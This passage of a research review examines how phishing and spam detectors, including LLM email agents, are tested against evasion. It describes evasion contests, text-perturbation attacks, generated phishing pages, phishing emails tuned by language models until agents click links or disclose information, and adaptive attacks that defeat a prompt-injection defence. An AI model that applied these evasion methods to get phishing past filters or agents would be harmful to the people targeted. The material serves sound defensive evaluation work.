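| Fine-tuned language model (GTE) | 97.5% | 85.8% | 54.3% | 8.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted only | 93.5% | 78.6% | 41.5% | 3.9% |

The columns differ only in their mix of pages. At the lowest base rate, more than nine in ten of the best detector's alarms are false. The ranking also depends on the measure. Gemini comes second in this table but last at all six base rates by average precision, which takes all thresholds into account.

 

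PhreshPhish includes no attack test. Its phishing pages contain whatever tricks their makers were using in 2024 and 2025, but nobody altered them to evade the detectors under test. The date-ordered split measures how well a detector copes with drift, which is weak evidence of how well it resists evasion. Hidden content alone defeated Yuan and colleagues' random forest, and a detector that scores well on PhreshPhish could still fail in a similar way. The collection also has no screenshots, so it can't test detectors such as Phishpedia that look for logos. Dalton and colleagues plan to release new versions regularly. This will keep the pages current, but scores will be comparable only between studies that use the same version.

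Sharing data does not by itself make attack results comparable, as the older DeltaPhish collection shows. *DeltaPhish* (2017) introduced a detector that finds phishing pages planted on hacked websites by comparing a suspicious page with the site's homepage. Its developers released their 1,012 phishing and 4,499 legitimate pages. They reported a detection rate above 99% on unaltered pages and above 70% under their own attacks. The later studies by Apruzzese, Montaruli and their colleagues used different detectors and attacks on these pages, and their recall figures under attack include both 92% and zero. Using the same pages does not show how much of the difference between these figures comes from the detector and how much from the attack.

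### A contest between attackers

Unlike the collections, the Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition (MLSEC) involved people who tried to evade particular detectors and could see how they were doing. In *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021), the security company CUJO AI describes the first phishing track from the organiser's side. It supplied ten artificial phishing pages and seven models that classified pages by their HTML. Contestants could edit the HTML and submit the result as often as they liked over six weeks.

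An altered page earned a point for each model that gave it a phishing probability below 0.1, provided the page still looked identical to the original in a browser. The maximum score was 70, and the organisers broke ties in favour of whoever had used fewer queries. Of the nine contestants, four scored 70, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The other five scored between 3 and 48, and one of them made 110,222 queries and scored 3.

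The published winning entries disguised the page's source code and relied on the browser to restore it when a visitor opened the page. A full submission took 70 queries, and the winner needed the equivalent of fewer than five submissions. CUJO AI's own testers had needed about 5,000 queries to reach the maximum score, although they knew something about how the models worked. If the company had published only its internal test, readers would have thought that evading the models took about fifteen times as many queries as the winner needed.

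The 70 points represent far fewer than 70 independent trials. CUJO AI expected that a trick would usually work on all of the pages or none, so it made the contest harder by varying the models instead. All seven models were versions of one detector. The first used its input features unchanged, and each later version limited the range of more features, so contestants gained less by pushing them to extreme values.

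MLSEC could rank attackers, because they all faced the same models, but not defences. Nobody could enter a detector, and the seven models were too closely related to represent different approaches. The scoring also ignored legitimate pages, so a model that labelled every page as phishing would have been impossible to beat even though it would be useless in practice. To compare defences, the organisers would have had to hold the attackers' effort constant, report results for each model and measure false positives.

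The 2022 contest had ten pages and eight models, for a maximum of 80 points. According to Adversa AI's *MLSec 2022* (2022), written by one of the organisers, CUJO AI stopped the earlier attacks by training some of the new models on the page structure that a program produced from the HTML. Biagio Montaruli, lead author of *Raze to the Ground*, won the phishing track.

Gao, Ampel and Samtani came third, as they describe in *Evading Anti-Phishing Models* (2024). They first copied the approach of the 2021 winners, but it now earned only 20 points, evading two of the eight models on every page and the other six on none. They then combined phishing and harmless content in a different way, trying material from ten legitimate websites. With the best of these, they counted 67 scores below the limit of 0.1, but four of the ten pages failed the check for identical appearance, and the team finished with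 46 points.

If CUJO AI had tested its new models only on the previous year's winning attacks, it would have recorded 60 successful defences out of 80. Three researchers overcame most of those defences in the same contest. Because the limit of 0.1 was strict, even their final result overstates how well the models did. None of the 80 scores in their last attempt was above 0.13, so a detector that flags pages at a probability of 0.5 would have flagged none of the pages.

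Gao and colleagues' figures also confirm how little the pages and models differed. The eight models gave the first unaltered page only four distinct scores. In the first attempt, the first model gave all ten altered pages a score of either 0.009 or 0.010.

### Text attacks that others can rerun

A test is easier to repeat when the attacks come as software than when it relies on people choosing to enter a contest. In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* (2022), Chen, Gao and colleagues released Advbench, a set of ten text datasets for five security tasks. Two of the datasets are for spam detection. They built these from the Enron and SpamAssassin email collections and kept only the body of each message.

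The title refers to a common requirement in research on text attacks that readers should hardly notice the changes. Chen and colleagues argue that a real attacker wants to get past the filter and convey the message, and will accept visible changes to do so. They therefore prioritize the attack success rate, the preservation of meaning and the number of queries over small changes and fluent language. They acknowledge that fluency matters more for spam, which has to persuade its readers.

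The attacker in this test sees only whether the filter accepts or blocks a message. The researchers ran five published attack methods, one of them at two strengths, and their own simple method, ROCKET, which combines misspellings with added distracting words. Every attack targeted the same type of classifier, a fine-tuned version of the language model BERT.

The attacks rarely succeeded against the spam filters. On SpamAssassin, the highest success rate was 2.2%, from a method that averaged more than 4,300 queries per message. On Enron, the highest was 6.5%, from ROCKET, which averaged 57 queries per message. By contrast, ROCKET succeeded 97.2% of the time on a collection of computer-generated product reviews.

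Chen and colleagues attribute the low rates to the limited feedback and to distinctive features of these tasks. The makeup of the Enron collection may also contribute. Its legitimate messages come from employees of one company and its spam from unrelated sources, so a classifier can separate the two partly by using words related to the company's business. Misspelling a few words in an advertisement doesn't make it resemble internal mail about energy trading. If this is the explanation, the filter would be much easier to evade in an ordinary inbox, where legitimate mail is more varied.

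Hotoğlu and colleagues' character insertions did far more damage to filters trained on Enron, but their attacker saw a filter's scores and altered legitimate mail as well. Read separately, the two studies would give very different impressions of how robust spam filters are on this collection.

Human judges rated how well altered texts kept their meaning on a scale from 0 to 2, but the published scores cover only disinformation and abusive language. The method that did best on SpamAssassin scored below 0.5 on both tasks, so some of its few successes against spam filters may have changed the message too much to work as spam. Another method, ROCKET, scored 1.78 and 1.98 on the same tasks.

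Advbench was tested on one type of classifier, so its results compare attacks, much as MLSEC compared attackers. Chen, Gao and colleagues later turned to comparing models in *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*. They criticised existing robustness evaluations for narrow coverage, impractical procedures and invalid altered texts, and proposed a unified automatic framework.

### Generated phishing pages

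*From ML to LLM* (Kulkarni, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) introduces PhishOracle, a tool that turns a legitimate web page into a phishing page. It chooses at random from 12 changes to the page's content and five to its appearance. Some add features of a phishing site, such as a login form that stores the password. Others disguise the brand's logo, for instance by fading, rotating or blurring it. The tool also generates a web address similar to the real one.

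It does not consult the detector at any point, so its output is a static attack set. The researchers retrained three published detectors on recent data and compared them with an LLM-based detector that used Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older Google model. They ran the LLM once on HTML and once on screenshots:

| Detector | Recall on real phishing pages | Recall on generated pages | Number of generated pages |
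|---|---|---|---|
| Stack model (URL and HTML) | 98.3% | 70.9% | 1,000 |
| LLM, HTML only | 73.8% | 67.6% | 1,000 |
| VisualPhishNet (screenshots) | 88.4% | 72.9% | 107 |
| Phishpedia (logos) | 81.6% | 40.0% | 170 |
| LLM, screenshots only | 97.3% | 79.5% | 170 |

These falls do not measure the effect of the disguises alone, because the first column of figures comes from pages that criminals made and the second from copies of legitimate pages that the tool had modified. A copy of a bank's login page might be harder to recognise than a typical phishing page even with its logo intact. To isolate that effect, researchers would need a control set of copied pages with a working login form and no other changes.

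Precision has the same problem. Phishpedia's precision fell from 97.3% on real phishing pages to 76.4% on generated ones because it raised fewer correct alarms, while its false alarms stayed at 21 on 82 legitimate pages. Kulkarni and colleagues present this fall as part of Phishpedia's decline. Phishpedia detected 742 of the 909 real phishing pages, and 742 out of 763 alarms is 97.2%. It detected 68 of the 170 generated pages, and 68 out of 89 alarms is 76.4%. The false positive rate was about 26% in both tests, which is far too high for use.

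Kulkarni and colleagues did more than most to check whether the generated pages would deceive people. They showed screenshots to participants, who on average took about 48% of the pages for legitimate ones. They also put eight generated pages online and tracked them for nine days through VirusTotal, which combines the verdicts of more than 90 security products. On the first day, one product flagged one page. By the third day, 18 products flagged the imitation of Microsoft and 16 flagged the imitation of Yahoo, and the counts then stayed stable. The test included no unaltered phishing pages for comparison, so it's unclear whether the changes delayed detection or whether any new page would have taken as long.

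The researchers have published the tool and the pages they generated, so another team can rerun the same attack set or create pages for other brands. New pages would form a different test because the tool selects its changes at random.

### Emails tuned to an agent

The attack software in Advbench adjusts each message according to the filter's decisions. *AgentPhishing* instead tunes the instructions given to a language model that writes new emails. It tests LLM agents that handle email for a user. An agent receives a message and chooses an action, such as reporting it, archiving it, replying or clicking a link, and may also draft a reply. Nothing is actually sent or clicked.

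Tan and colleagues compute two rates from these choices. The detection rate D is the share of phishing emails that the agent reports, archives, ignores or unsubscribes from. The compliance rate C is the share for which it clicks a link, provides information or drafts an unsafe reply. They combine these into a susceptibility score:

J = 0.5(1 − D) + 0.3C + 0.2(1 − F₁)

F₁ is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, so it also reflects how the agent treats harmless emails. A higher J means the agent is more vulnerable.

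The attack works by trial and error. One language model writes emails according to a set of instructions, and another proposes a change to those instructions. A judge, also a language model, rates a sample of the resulting emails for realism. If the average rating is high enough, the agent under test receives a fresh batch, and the program keeps the change only if J has risen. The results for the six agents were:

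| Agent's model | Detection, old public emails | Detection, new emails before tuning | Detection, tuned emails | Compliance, tuned emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 100% | 92% | 0% | 83% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 100% | 75% | 17% | 58% |
| Grok-4.20 | 100% | 83% | 17% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 45% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

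The middle column separates the effect of new emails from the effect of tuning. Newly written emails alone caused few failures, and most of the drop for the first four agents came after tuning. The size of the drop is uncertain because each rate for tuned emails is based on 11 or 12 phishing messages. The program also kept the attacker's best result from up to 25 rounds, so chance differences between batches favoured the attacker.

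A failed attack is weak evidence that a classifier is robust. Gemini caught every email tuned against it but only 64% of those tuned against Qwen, so the search against Gemini had missed weaknesses that were there. Claude Sonnet 5 caught every email in all six sets.

Tan and colleagues then looked for what the missed emails had in common. Emails were more likely to escape detection when they presented the request as part of work already under way, and less likely when they stressed urgency or authority. The researchers used these patterns to draft one general set of instructions for writing phishing emails and tested the resulting emails on nine other agents. The four that used GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen-Turbo and Qwen-Max detected fewer than 10% of the emails and complied with more than 45%. The other five detected at least 91%.

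Those high detection rates are largely due to the scoring rule. Archiving a phishing email counts as detection whether or not the agent recognised the fraud, and archiving a harmless one counts as a false alarm even when that is a sensible way to handle a routine update. The batch for this test contained 11 phishing emails and 9 harmless ones. An agent that archived all 20 without reading them would have a detection rate of 100%, a compliance rate of zero and a J of 0.058. Claude Opus 4.8 had exactly this score because it took one of the four "safe" actions on every email, and GPT-5.6 did so on all but one. The compliance rate is easier to interpret, since an agent that discloses a password has failed under any definition of detection.

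Claude Opus 4.8 both proposed the changes and judged whether the results were realistic, and no person checked its ratings. The realism rule also excludes prompt injection, which *Clouding the Mirror* tested on web pages. This keeps the test focused on persuasion, but a criminal targeting an AI agent doesn't have to persuade a person and would have no reason to follow the rule.

Tan and colleagues released their code and instructions but withheld the emails, to avoid distributing a ready-made phishing collection. Other researchers can generate similar emails but can't repeat the test on the same ones. They also cite other recent work with an attack component, including *PhishRewrite*, a benchmark in which LLMs rewrite phishing to evade detectors, and *AgentBait*, which tests web agents with predefined kinds of deception.

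### The tests compared

| Test | What is fixed | Who supplies the attacks | What is scored | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC 2005–2007, CEAS 2008 | Emails | Nobody | Filtering of unaltered mail | Any response to the filter; current messages |
| PhreshPhish | Pages, date-ordered split, base rates | Nobody | Precision and recall | Attacks; screenshots |
| MLSEC 2021 and 2022 | Pages, models, appearance check | Human contestants | Evasions, with ties in 2021 decided by queries | Competing defences; false positives |
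| Advbench | Texts, attack software | Published methods and ROCKET | Attack success, queries, meaning | More than one type of classifier; validity scores for spam |
| PhishOracle | Tool and a published set of pages | Random changes, not tuned to the detector | Precision and recall | Adaptive attacks; an unaltered control set |
| AgentPhishing | Procedure, instructions, scoring rule | Language models that adapt to the agent | Detection, compliance, F₁ | Published emails; large samples; human realism checks |

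## Why has no common robustness benchmark taken hold?

Many developers of phishing detectors publish no test against evasion, so they have had little use for a shared one. Alam, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 55 papers from 2010 to 2025, each of which introduced a detector of phishing websites. Two language models drafted ratings of each paper against fixed criteria, and two experts checked them. A paper rated high on resistance to active attacks if its developers had tested a diverse set of attacks suited to what their detector reads, medium if they had tested only some, and low if they had tested none. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

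| What the detector relies on | Papers | Diverse attacks | Some attacks | No attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features of the URL or page | 35 | 2 | 7 | 26 |
| Similarity to a stored legitimate page | 7 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| The brand the page claims, checked against outside sources | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| A combination of these | 9 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| All | 55 | 5 | 20 | 30 |

Most of the papers that report no attack test are about feature-based detectors. Of the other 20 papers, 16 report some form of attack test. These proportions may differ elsewhere, because the review leaves out email and SMS and favours widely cited papers among the feature-based ones. The lack of testing only partly explains why no common benchmark has taken hold, since 25 teams did test an attack and had no common test to run.

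### Data that disappear or stay private

An email test needs legitimate messages as well as malicious ones, or it can't measure false positives. People can donate the phishing they receive without revealing much about themselves, but sharing an ordinary inbox exposes its owner and everyone who wrote to them. The legitimate mail in public collections therefore tends to come from unusual sources. Ling-Spam's legitimate messages came from an academic mailing list, and the Enron messages became public because US regulators released them during an investigation of the company.

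Many phishing datasets are available, but researchers often don't use them. Dalton and colleagues found 63 on five dataset-hosting sites, of which 21 contained emails or text messages and only six contained both the URL and the HTML of web pages. *A systematic literature review of large language models* covers 36 studies of language models and phishing, most of which relied on manually generated datasets instead of public benchmarks. This is probably because the public email datasets are old or unrepresentative, and privacy would explain why nobody has replaced them, but both explanations are inferences.

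Web pages raise fewer privacy problems, although Dalton and colleagues removed pages that seemed to contain personal information. The main difficulty is that phishing pages don't last. When a phisher plants a page on a hacked website, the site's owner or hosting provider often deletes it soon after someone reports it. If a program tries to save the page after that, it saves a takedown notice or an error message instead, which the dataset then lists as a phishing page.

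Cloaking produces the same kind of error while the page is still up. The phisher's server checks the visitor's IP address or browser type, then shows the fake login form to victims and harmless content to suspected scanners. Some phishing sites also put a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop automated visitors, in front of the page. Help Net Security's *PhishLumos*, a news report from June 2026, describes cloaking and the blocking of automated retrieval as increasingly common.

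Dalton and colleagues estimated the extent of the problem by running their cleaning procedure on two earlier collections. It rejected 65.5% of the phishing samples in one and 43.8% in the other. In the first, 12,715 of the 27,280 samples had titles such as "404 Not Found". Some of the other rejected samples were duplicates or had no HTML, so the percentages overstate the rate of wrong labels. The procedure rejected fewer than 1% of the phishing pages in their own collection, as expected, because they had already used it to clean that collection.

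Wrong labels can make a detector look either weaker or stronger in an attack test than it is. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 "phishing pages" in a test are takedown notices. A perfect detector would accept all 200 as harmless, so its recall would appear to be 80%. If the researchers then apply an attack to every page and count each accepted page as an evasion, the attack success rate against this perfect detector would be 20%. A worse detector that had learned from similar data to treat takedown notices as phishing would look better on both measures.

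Careful collection reduces the problem. Dalton and colleagues visited pages within minutes of a report, using real browsers and a variety of IP addresses. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2024) came with a public dataset of 451,514 phishing pages, including HTML and screenshots. A licence from the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body that circulates phishing reports, prevented the release of the URLs. Without the URLs, other researchers can test whether a reference-based detector recognises the brand on a page, but they can't run its check of the page's real domain.

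Even a perfect copy of a page is not enough to test some newer detectors. *Less Defined Knowledge and More True Alarms* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced PhishLLM, which uses a language model to work out which brand a page imitates. According to the University of Illinois lecture slides *PhishLLM*, it then searches the web for the brand's logo and checks whether search engines have indexed the site. It also looks for a request for login details, and can click on buttons or links that seem likely to lead to one.

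Clicking "Continue" on a saved copy of a phishing site usually leads nowhere, because the phisher's server has gone and nobody recorded the next page. The detector then has to decide without the login form it would have found on the live site. If it fails to flag the page, researchers can't tell whether the detector or the archive was at fault. They also can't test an attack that hides the form behind a further click. The detector's web searches cause a similar problem, because the results may have changed since the day of the fraud.

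Detectors that investigate the infrastructure behind a page are even harder to test from an archive. When the system in *PhishLumos* (2025) finds a page inaccessible, it looks for other sites that share the page's IP addresses or security certificates. This search depends on outside records of network addresses and past scans, and a fair test would have to preserve those records as they stood at the time. The test would also have to distinguish pages that a phisher was hiding from pages that a hosting company had removed, which may look the same to the system.

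These obstacles explain much of why tests of email filters are unrealistic and why no shared test covers detectors that interact with live sites. They explain much less of why no common benchmark has taken hold for detectors that read a single saved page, because large collections of such pages now exist. Pages made specifically for a test also don't vanish, and both MLSEC and *Clouding the Mirror* used them.

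### Detectors that nobody else can run

Researchers can compare detectors under attack only if they can run them. In *Towards Adversarial Phishing Detection*, Panum, Hageman and colleagues (2020) examined 18 detection methods, 16 for websites and two for email, chosen because they were among the most cited or used new techniques. None had a publicly accessible implementation. The methods were also difficult to rebuild, because many relied on private datasets or on outside services that no longer existed in the same form, such as older search engines. Most of the papers also didn't list everything the detector took into account.

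Only two of the 18, DeltaPhish and WhiteNet (later renamed VisualPhishNet), had been tested for robustness by their developers. Outsiders had no code to run, so they could not check whether an altered page evaded the other 16. In 2020, lack of access alone was enough to prevent a comparison of the best-known methods.

Broader surveys found a similar problem across security research. Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility*, examined 744 machine-learning papers from the four leading security conferences between 2013 and 2022. They found no code for 60% of the papers. Where there was code, they spent up to an hour trying to get it to work, and 56% of it did not run at all.

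Access has improved since then. *Not All Those Who Share Are Lost* (Vansteenhuyse, Bols and colleagues, 2026) analysed nearly 9,000 papers from the same four conferences and found that the sharing of code and data has risen steadily since 2000, with large differences between subfields. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) collected 1,388 releases containing code from papers that these conferences published between 2023 and 2025. At one of them, the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium, reviewers evaluated 38 releases in 2024, 63 in 2025 and 114 in 2026, according to *Security Conferences*. USENIX, which runs another, now requires authors to share their code and data or explain convincingly why they can't.

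Phishing researchers have also been sharing more of their code and models. Liu and colleagues released PhishLLM's code, and *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* came with retrained versions of the detectors it tested. Kulkarni and colleagues were able to retrain VisualPhishNet, one of the methods that had been unavailable to Panum and colleagues.

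Published code can still be hard to use. *Even Verified Cybersecurity Research Artifacts Can Be Hard to Reuse* (Ballon, 2026) describes how Mirkovic, Liang and Balenson tested 97 code releases whose results conference reviewers had already reproduced. By the time of the test, about 12% were missing or incomplete, and 23 others needed hardware or software outside the standard setup. Of the remaining 62, 43 ran within an hour, and only 23 of those took less than ten minutes of active work. Three releases had stopped working within four months of passing review. Anyone running a benchmark of 20 detectors would have to do this work for each detector, and again whenever the software it depends on changed.

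The filters that protect most people pose a separate problem because email providers and browser makers don't publish their current models. They have good reason not to, since attackers would study them. These companies can also update a filter at any time without notice. The commercial verdicts on Kulkarni and colleagues' test pages, for instance, changed within three days. Outsiders can't tell whether such a change comes from an updated blocklist or a better classifier. A robustness score for a commercial filter may therefore describe a version that nobody can test again.

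Lack of access is a weaker explanation now than it was in 2020. It still prevents outsiders from adapting attacks to a closed filter, but developers can take part in a shared test without giving their detectors away. They can run the organisers' tests on their own machines and submit the results.

### No common input and no natural limit

Research on image classifiers had an advantage here, because every classifier in a comparison could take the same pixels. An attacker adds a change δ to the image x, and the rule of the test is

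‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε,

where ‖δ‖ₚ measures the size of the change and ε is the limit. In the most common version, the size is the largest change to any pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.01, no value may change by more than one hundredth of the full range. People barely notice such a change, so a picture of a cat remains a picture of a cat, and nobody has to check each altered image by hand.

Panum and colleagues describe this rule, which limits attackers to small changes, and it can also be applied to detectors that read screenshots. In one of their experiments, they raised the colour saturation of web-page images by 1%, which is almost invisible. But the rule is stricter than the limits a real phisher faces. A victim never sees the original version of the phishing page and can only compare the altered one with a memory of the brand's real page, so a phisher can make large changes that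 the rule would forbid.

For the other inputs, the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect. The addresses apple.com and app1e.com differ by one character but can belong to different owners. Adding a thousand hidden elements to a page's HTML may change nothing that a visitor sees, while deleting one form may stop the page from collecting passwords. Edit distance has the same weakness for emails.

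The detectors also differ too much to be tested against the same attacks. Blurring a logo doesn't affect a detector that reads only the URL, and hiding text doesn't affect one that compares logos. In their review, Alam and colleagues therefore judged each detector only on attacks within its stated scope. One detector received the top rating for robustness even though its developers had not tested it against attacks that load content after the page opens, which were outside its scope. Two detectors with the same rating may therefore have faced entirely different attacks.

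This convincingly explains why no single attack set or limit serves every phishing and spam classifier, but not why each kind of input lacks a standard test. Developers of HTML detectors could agree on a set of permitted edits without waiting for developers of SMS filters. They wouldn't need a natural limit either, since the organisers of MLSEC chose identical appearance as their rule and contestants accepted it.

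### Little credit, and some danger

Building a benchmark takes a lot of work, and researchers get less credit for it than for a new detector. Olszewski and colleagues say the security research community often values reproducibility work less than new findings, and they estimate that their study took eight person-years. Crowder, Lu and colleagues (2025) make a similar complaint about datasets in *Data to Infinity and Beyond*. Conferences award badges for working code, but their reviewers don't assess whether others could reuse the data.

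Crowder and colleagues also measured whether datasets were available and reused after publication. They found 948 papers from 2019 to 2023 in security, internet measurement and user studies that offered a dataset as a main contribution. About 60% of these papers had no statement on whether the data were available, and the researchers could obtain 265 of the datasets. Among the datasets whose papers had at least 20 citations, later studies had not used 41%, and the rest had a median of two uses. Someone who builds a phishing benchmark therefore can't count on others adopting it, even if the paper is widely cited.

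In *Position Paper* (2026), Mirkovic and Balenson argue that the badges have made more code available but have not led research teams to build on each other's work. This fits phishing research, where several teams used the DeltaPhish pages but each brought its own attacks. None of these studies tested whether better rewards would produce a common benchmark, so that link is an inference.

A robustness benchmark also loses value faster than most datasets. Once an attack set is public, developers can train on it, and a detector may then recognise those attacks but still miss new ones. In 2022, CUJO AI's models blocked most of the previous year's winning approach, but revised attacks still evaded them. Somebody therefore has to keep producing new attacks, and probably gets even less credit for the second or third edition of a benchmark than for the first.

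Publishing attacks may help criminals too, though how much depends on what the researchers release. The 7,223 original and altered screenshots that accompany *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* are of little direct use to a phisher, because a screenshot can't collect a password. A working page or a finished email is more dangerous, particularly if it comes with evidence that a current filter accepts it. Releasing ordinary phishing pages adds less danger, because criminals can already download complete phishing kits, some for free.

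Researchers differ on how much attack material to release. Kulkarni and colleagues published their generated pages along with the tool that made them. Tan and colleagues withheld their tuned emails, but a capable criminal could still use their released code to produce similar ones. Sharing attack samples and code only with approved researchers would better prevent misuse and still let others repeat the exact test, although somebody would have to vet the applicants.

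The danger of misuse is a good reason to limit some releases, but there is little evidence that it has stopped anyone from building a benchmark. Ageing and lack of credit are more plausible causes because they discourage the continued work that a standard test needs.

### What malware researchers managed to do

Research on Android malware faces many of the same obstacles. Criminals alter malicious apps to get them past detectors, commercial scanners are closed, and a published app that evades them could be misused. *Towards a Fair Comparison and Realistic Evaluation Framework of Android Malware Detectors* (2022) found that none of the developers whose detectors it compared had tested them against evasion techniques. Realistic attacks also take a lot of work, because an altered app still has to run. *Defending against Adversarial Malware Attacks on ML-based Android Malware Detection Systems*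 (2025) points out that taking an app apart and rebuilding it requires far more time than changing the numbers in a feature list.

Malware researchers have nevertheless held shared robustness contests. Sotgiu, Pintor and colleagues at the University of Cagliari organised one for Android in 2025. It was part of ELSA, a European project on safe and secure AI, and they presented the awards at SaTML, a conference on trustworthy machine learning. Unlike the phishing track of MLSEC, this contest let researchers enter their own detectors. It had three tracks:

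| Track | What changes in the test | What the attacker knows | What decides the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-space attack | Up to 100 features of each malicious app | The features and the detector's scores, with unlimited queries | Recall under attack |
| Problem-space attack | The app itself, which must keep working, with up to 100 features altered | Nothing about the model or its features | Recall under attack |
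| Drift | The apps become newer over four rounds | No attacker | F₁ across the rounds |

*DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) describes the rules in detail. All entrants trained on the same 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019. For the two attack tracks, the organisers tested the detectors on 5,000 legitimate and 1,250 malicious apps from 2020 to 2022 and excluded any detector with a false positive rate above 1%, so a developer couldn't win by flagging every app.

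The organisers set rules on matters that phishing researchers have not agreed on. The limit of 100 altered features per Android app is arbitrary, but it is the same for everyone. In the first track, every detector had to use features from a shared list of about 1.46 million yes-or-no properties, such as whether an app requests a particular permission. In the second, developers could extract any features from the altered app, so detectors with different inputs could face the same attack. Entrants ran the organisers' code on their own detectors and submitted the results.

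An earlier Windows malware contest had separate tracks for attackers and defenders. According to its description on Ecosyste.ms, the organisers shared feature lists on request instead of the programs themselves. The description doesn't include a reason, but sharing only feature lists allows a contest to run without distributing working malware.

These contests show that a shared test is possible, but not that it will become a standard. Only five detectors qualified for the attack tracks of the Android contest, and four of them used methods already in the literature. The fifth, DeepTrust, won, with recall up to 266% higher than the next-best entry's under feature-space attack. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues had trained one of its two neural networks on examples with up to 100 altered features, the same limit as in the contest. The rules allowed this, but the result may not carry over to an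 attacker who can change more features.

The lack of a natural limit, the risk of misuse, the secrecy of commercial products and the greater credit for new methods did not prevent a shared test for malware, so these proposed causes are not decisive. They may still make such a test harder to run or less popular, and they could matter more for phishing, since the malware test was only one small contest.

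The two fields differ most clearly in their data. An Android app is a file that contains the code and settings many detectors need, and it can still be analysed long after criminals stop using it. *McNdroid* (2026) offers a malware benchmark that spans 12 years. Legitimate apps are also publicly available, whereas legitimate emails are private. A phishing page depends on a server that soon disappears, and some detectors need that server or search results from that time.

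The same comparison suggests that data problems no longer explain the lack of a common benchmark for detectors that read only a page's URL and HTML. PhreshPhish provides recent phishing and legitimate pages, and MLSEC provides a workable rule for which changes attackers may make. A benchmark still needs an organiser to combine them, admit competing detectors and renew the attacks each year. For email, an organiser would first need recent legitimate mail whose owners had agreed to share it.

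## Why does a defence look stronger when its authors choose the attacks?

Without a shared test, the people who build a phishing or spam defence usually also choose the attacks used to test it. Even if they choose in good faith and run every attack correctly, leaving out a permitted attack never makes the defence look weaker, because including it could only have lowered the robustness figure or left it unchanged.

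### The worst attack for each item

An attacker needs only one change that works, and can use a different change for each message or page. Robustness over a set of permitted attacks is therefore the share of malicious items that the detector still catches when each item undergoes the permitted attack that is worst for the detector. Let A be the set of permitted attacks and x₁, …, x_N the malicious items. Write a(x) for item x after attack a, and let d be 1 if the detector flags an item and 0 if it accepts it. Then

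R(A) = (1/N) Σᵢ min { d(a(xᵢ)) : a in A }.

The minimum is 1 for an item only if the detector catches it after every attack in A. Now let B be the attacks that the researchers actually tried, all of which belong to A. An item that the detector catches after every attack in A is also one that it catches after every attack in B, so

R(B) ≥ R(A).

Suppose a detector catches all of 100 unaltered phishing emails. Its developers try misspelling words and adding harmless text. They do not try moving the message into an image, which their threat model also permits. The emails fall into five groups:

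| Emails | Misspelled words | Added text | Text in an image (not tried) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| 40 | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| 10 | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| 5 | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| 5 | Missed | Missed | Caught |

The developers would report a robustness of 80%, because 20 emails escape the classifier under at least one of the two attacks they tried. With the image attack included, 60 emails escape and the robustness is 40%. That is lower than the 50% recall under the image attack alone, because ten of the emails caught under that attack escape under one of the others. If the developers had averaged their two recall figures, 90% and 85%, they would have reported 87.5%.

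The inequality gives the direction of the error but not its size. If the image attack had worked only on the 20 emails that already escaped detection, the figure would have stayed at 80%. The inequality also holds only if every tested attack is permitted. A test that counts broken pages as successful evasions can make a detector look weaker than it is.

Outside researchers also try only some of the possible attacks, so their figures are upper limits on robustness too. Developers' own figures still deserve more caution because of the attacks developers tend to leave out.

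### How a test misses the damaging attack

The easiest mistake is to test a defence on attacks that its developers used to train it. A classifier trained on altered examples may learn only those alterations. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found this problem in defences for large language models. One of these, MetaSecAlign, is a model trained to ignore malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. Such instructions succeeded 2% of the time in the published test, which used fixed attacks, and 96% of the time when Nasr and colleagues searched for attacks against that model. They note that training has given meaningful robustness only when it generates new attacks against the model as it learns, and then only against the kinds of attack generated.

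Researchers can also test a defence with attacks that take no account of it. In *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*, Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues (2025) added a step to their phishing filter that corrects misspellings and separates words that have been run together. They tested it with four attacks that alter characters, including one they designed. As they describe the procedure, the attack changes an email until the classifier accepts it, and only then is the email cleaned and classified again.

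Nothing in the attack therefore rules out misspellings that the corrector can repair. To make the test adaptive, the researchers would have to run the corrector on each candidate email before the classifier scores it, so that the attack keeps only changes that survive correction.

Under one attack, DeepWordBug, basic cleaning steps such as removing digits and symbols let the classifiers catch between 16% and 85% of the emails that had just evaded them. Kulal and colleagues conclude that their models are resilient. However, their test measures how well cleaning repairs changes that were made without taking it into account. The result is relevant to careless attackers, but not to an attacker who tests emails on the complete filter, including the cleaning.

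Other attacks fail because the researchers gave them too few attempts, chose poor settings or made a programming error. GCG, a standard method for attacking language models, takes about 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 queries each) to optimise one short piece of text. A team that stops much earlier may wrongly conclude that the defence is robust. Errors in running or reporting an attack are harder to spot. In Kulal and colleagues' results for filters without the spelling corrector, the random forest has identical figures under two attacks, including an average of 109.31 queries. The second attack took about 1,400 queries against the other four classifiers, so one set of random forest figures is probably a copy of the other.

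Gradient masking is a subtler problem. Many white-box attacks use the detector's gradient to find the small changes that lower its score fastest. If the defence makes the gradient zero or misleading, these attacks fail even though changes that evade the detector still exist.

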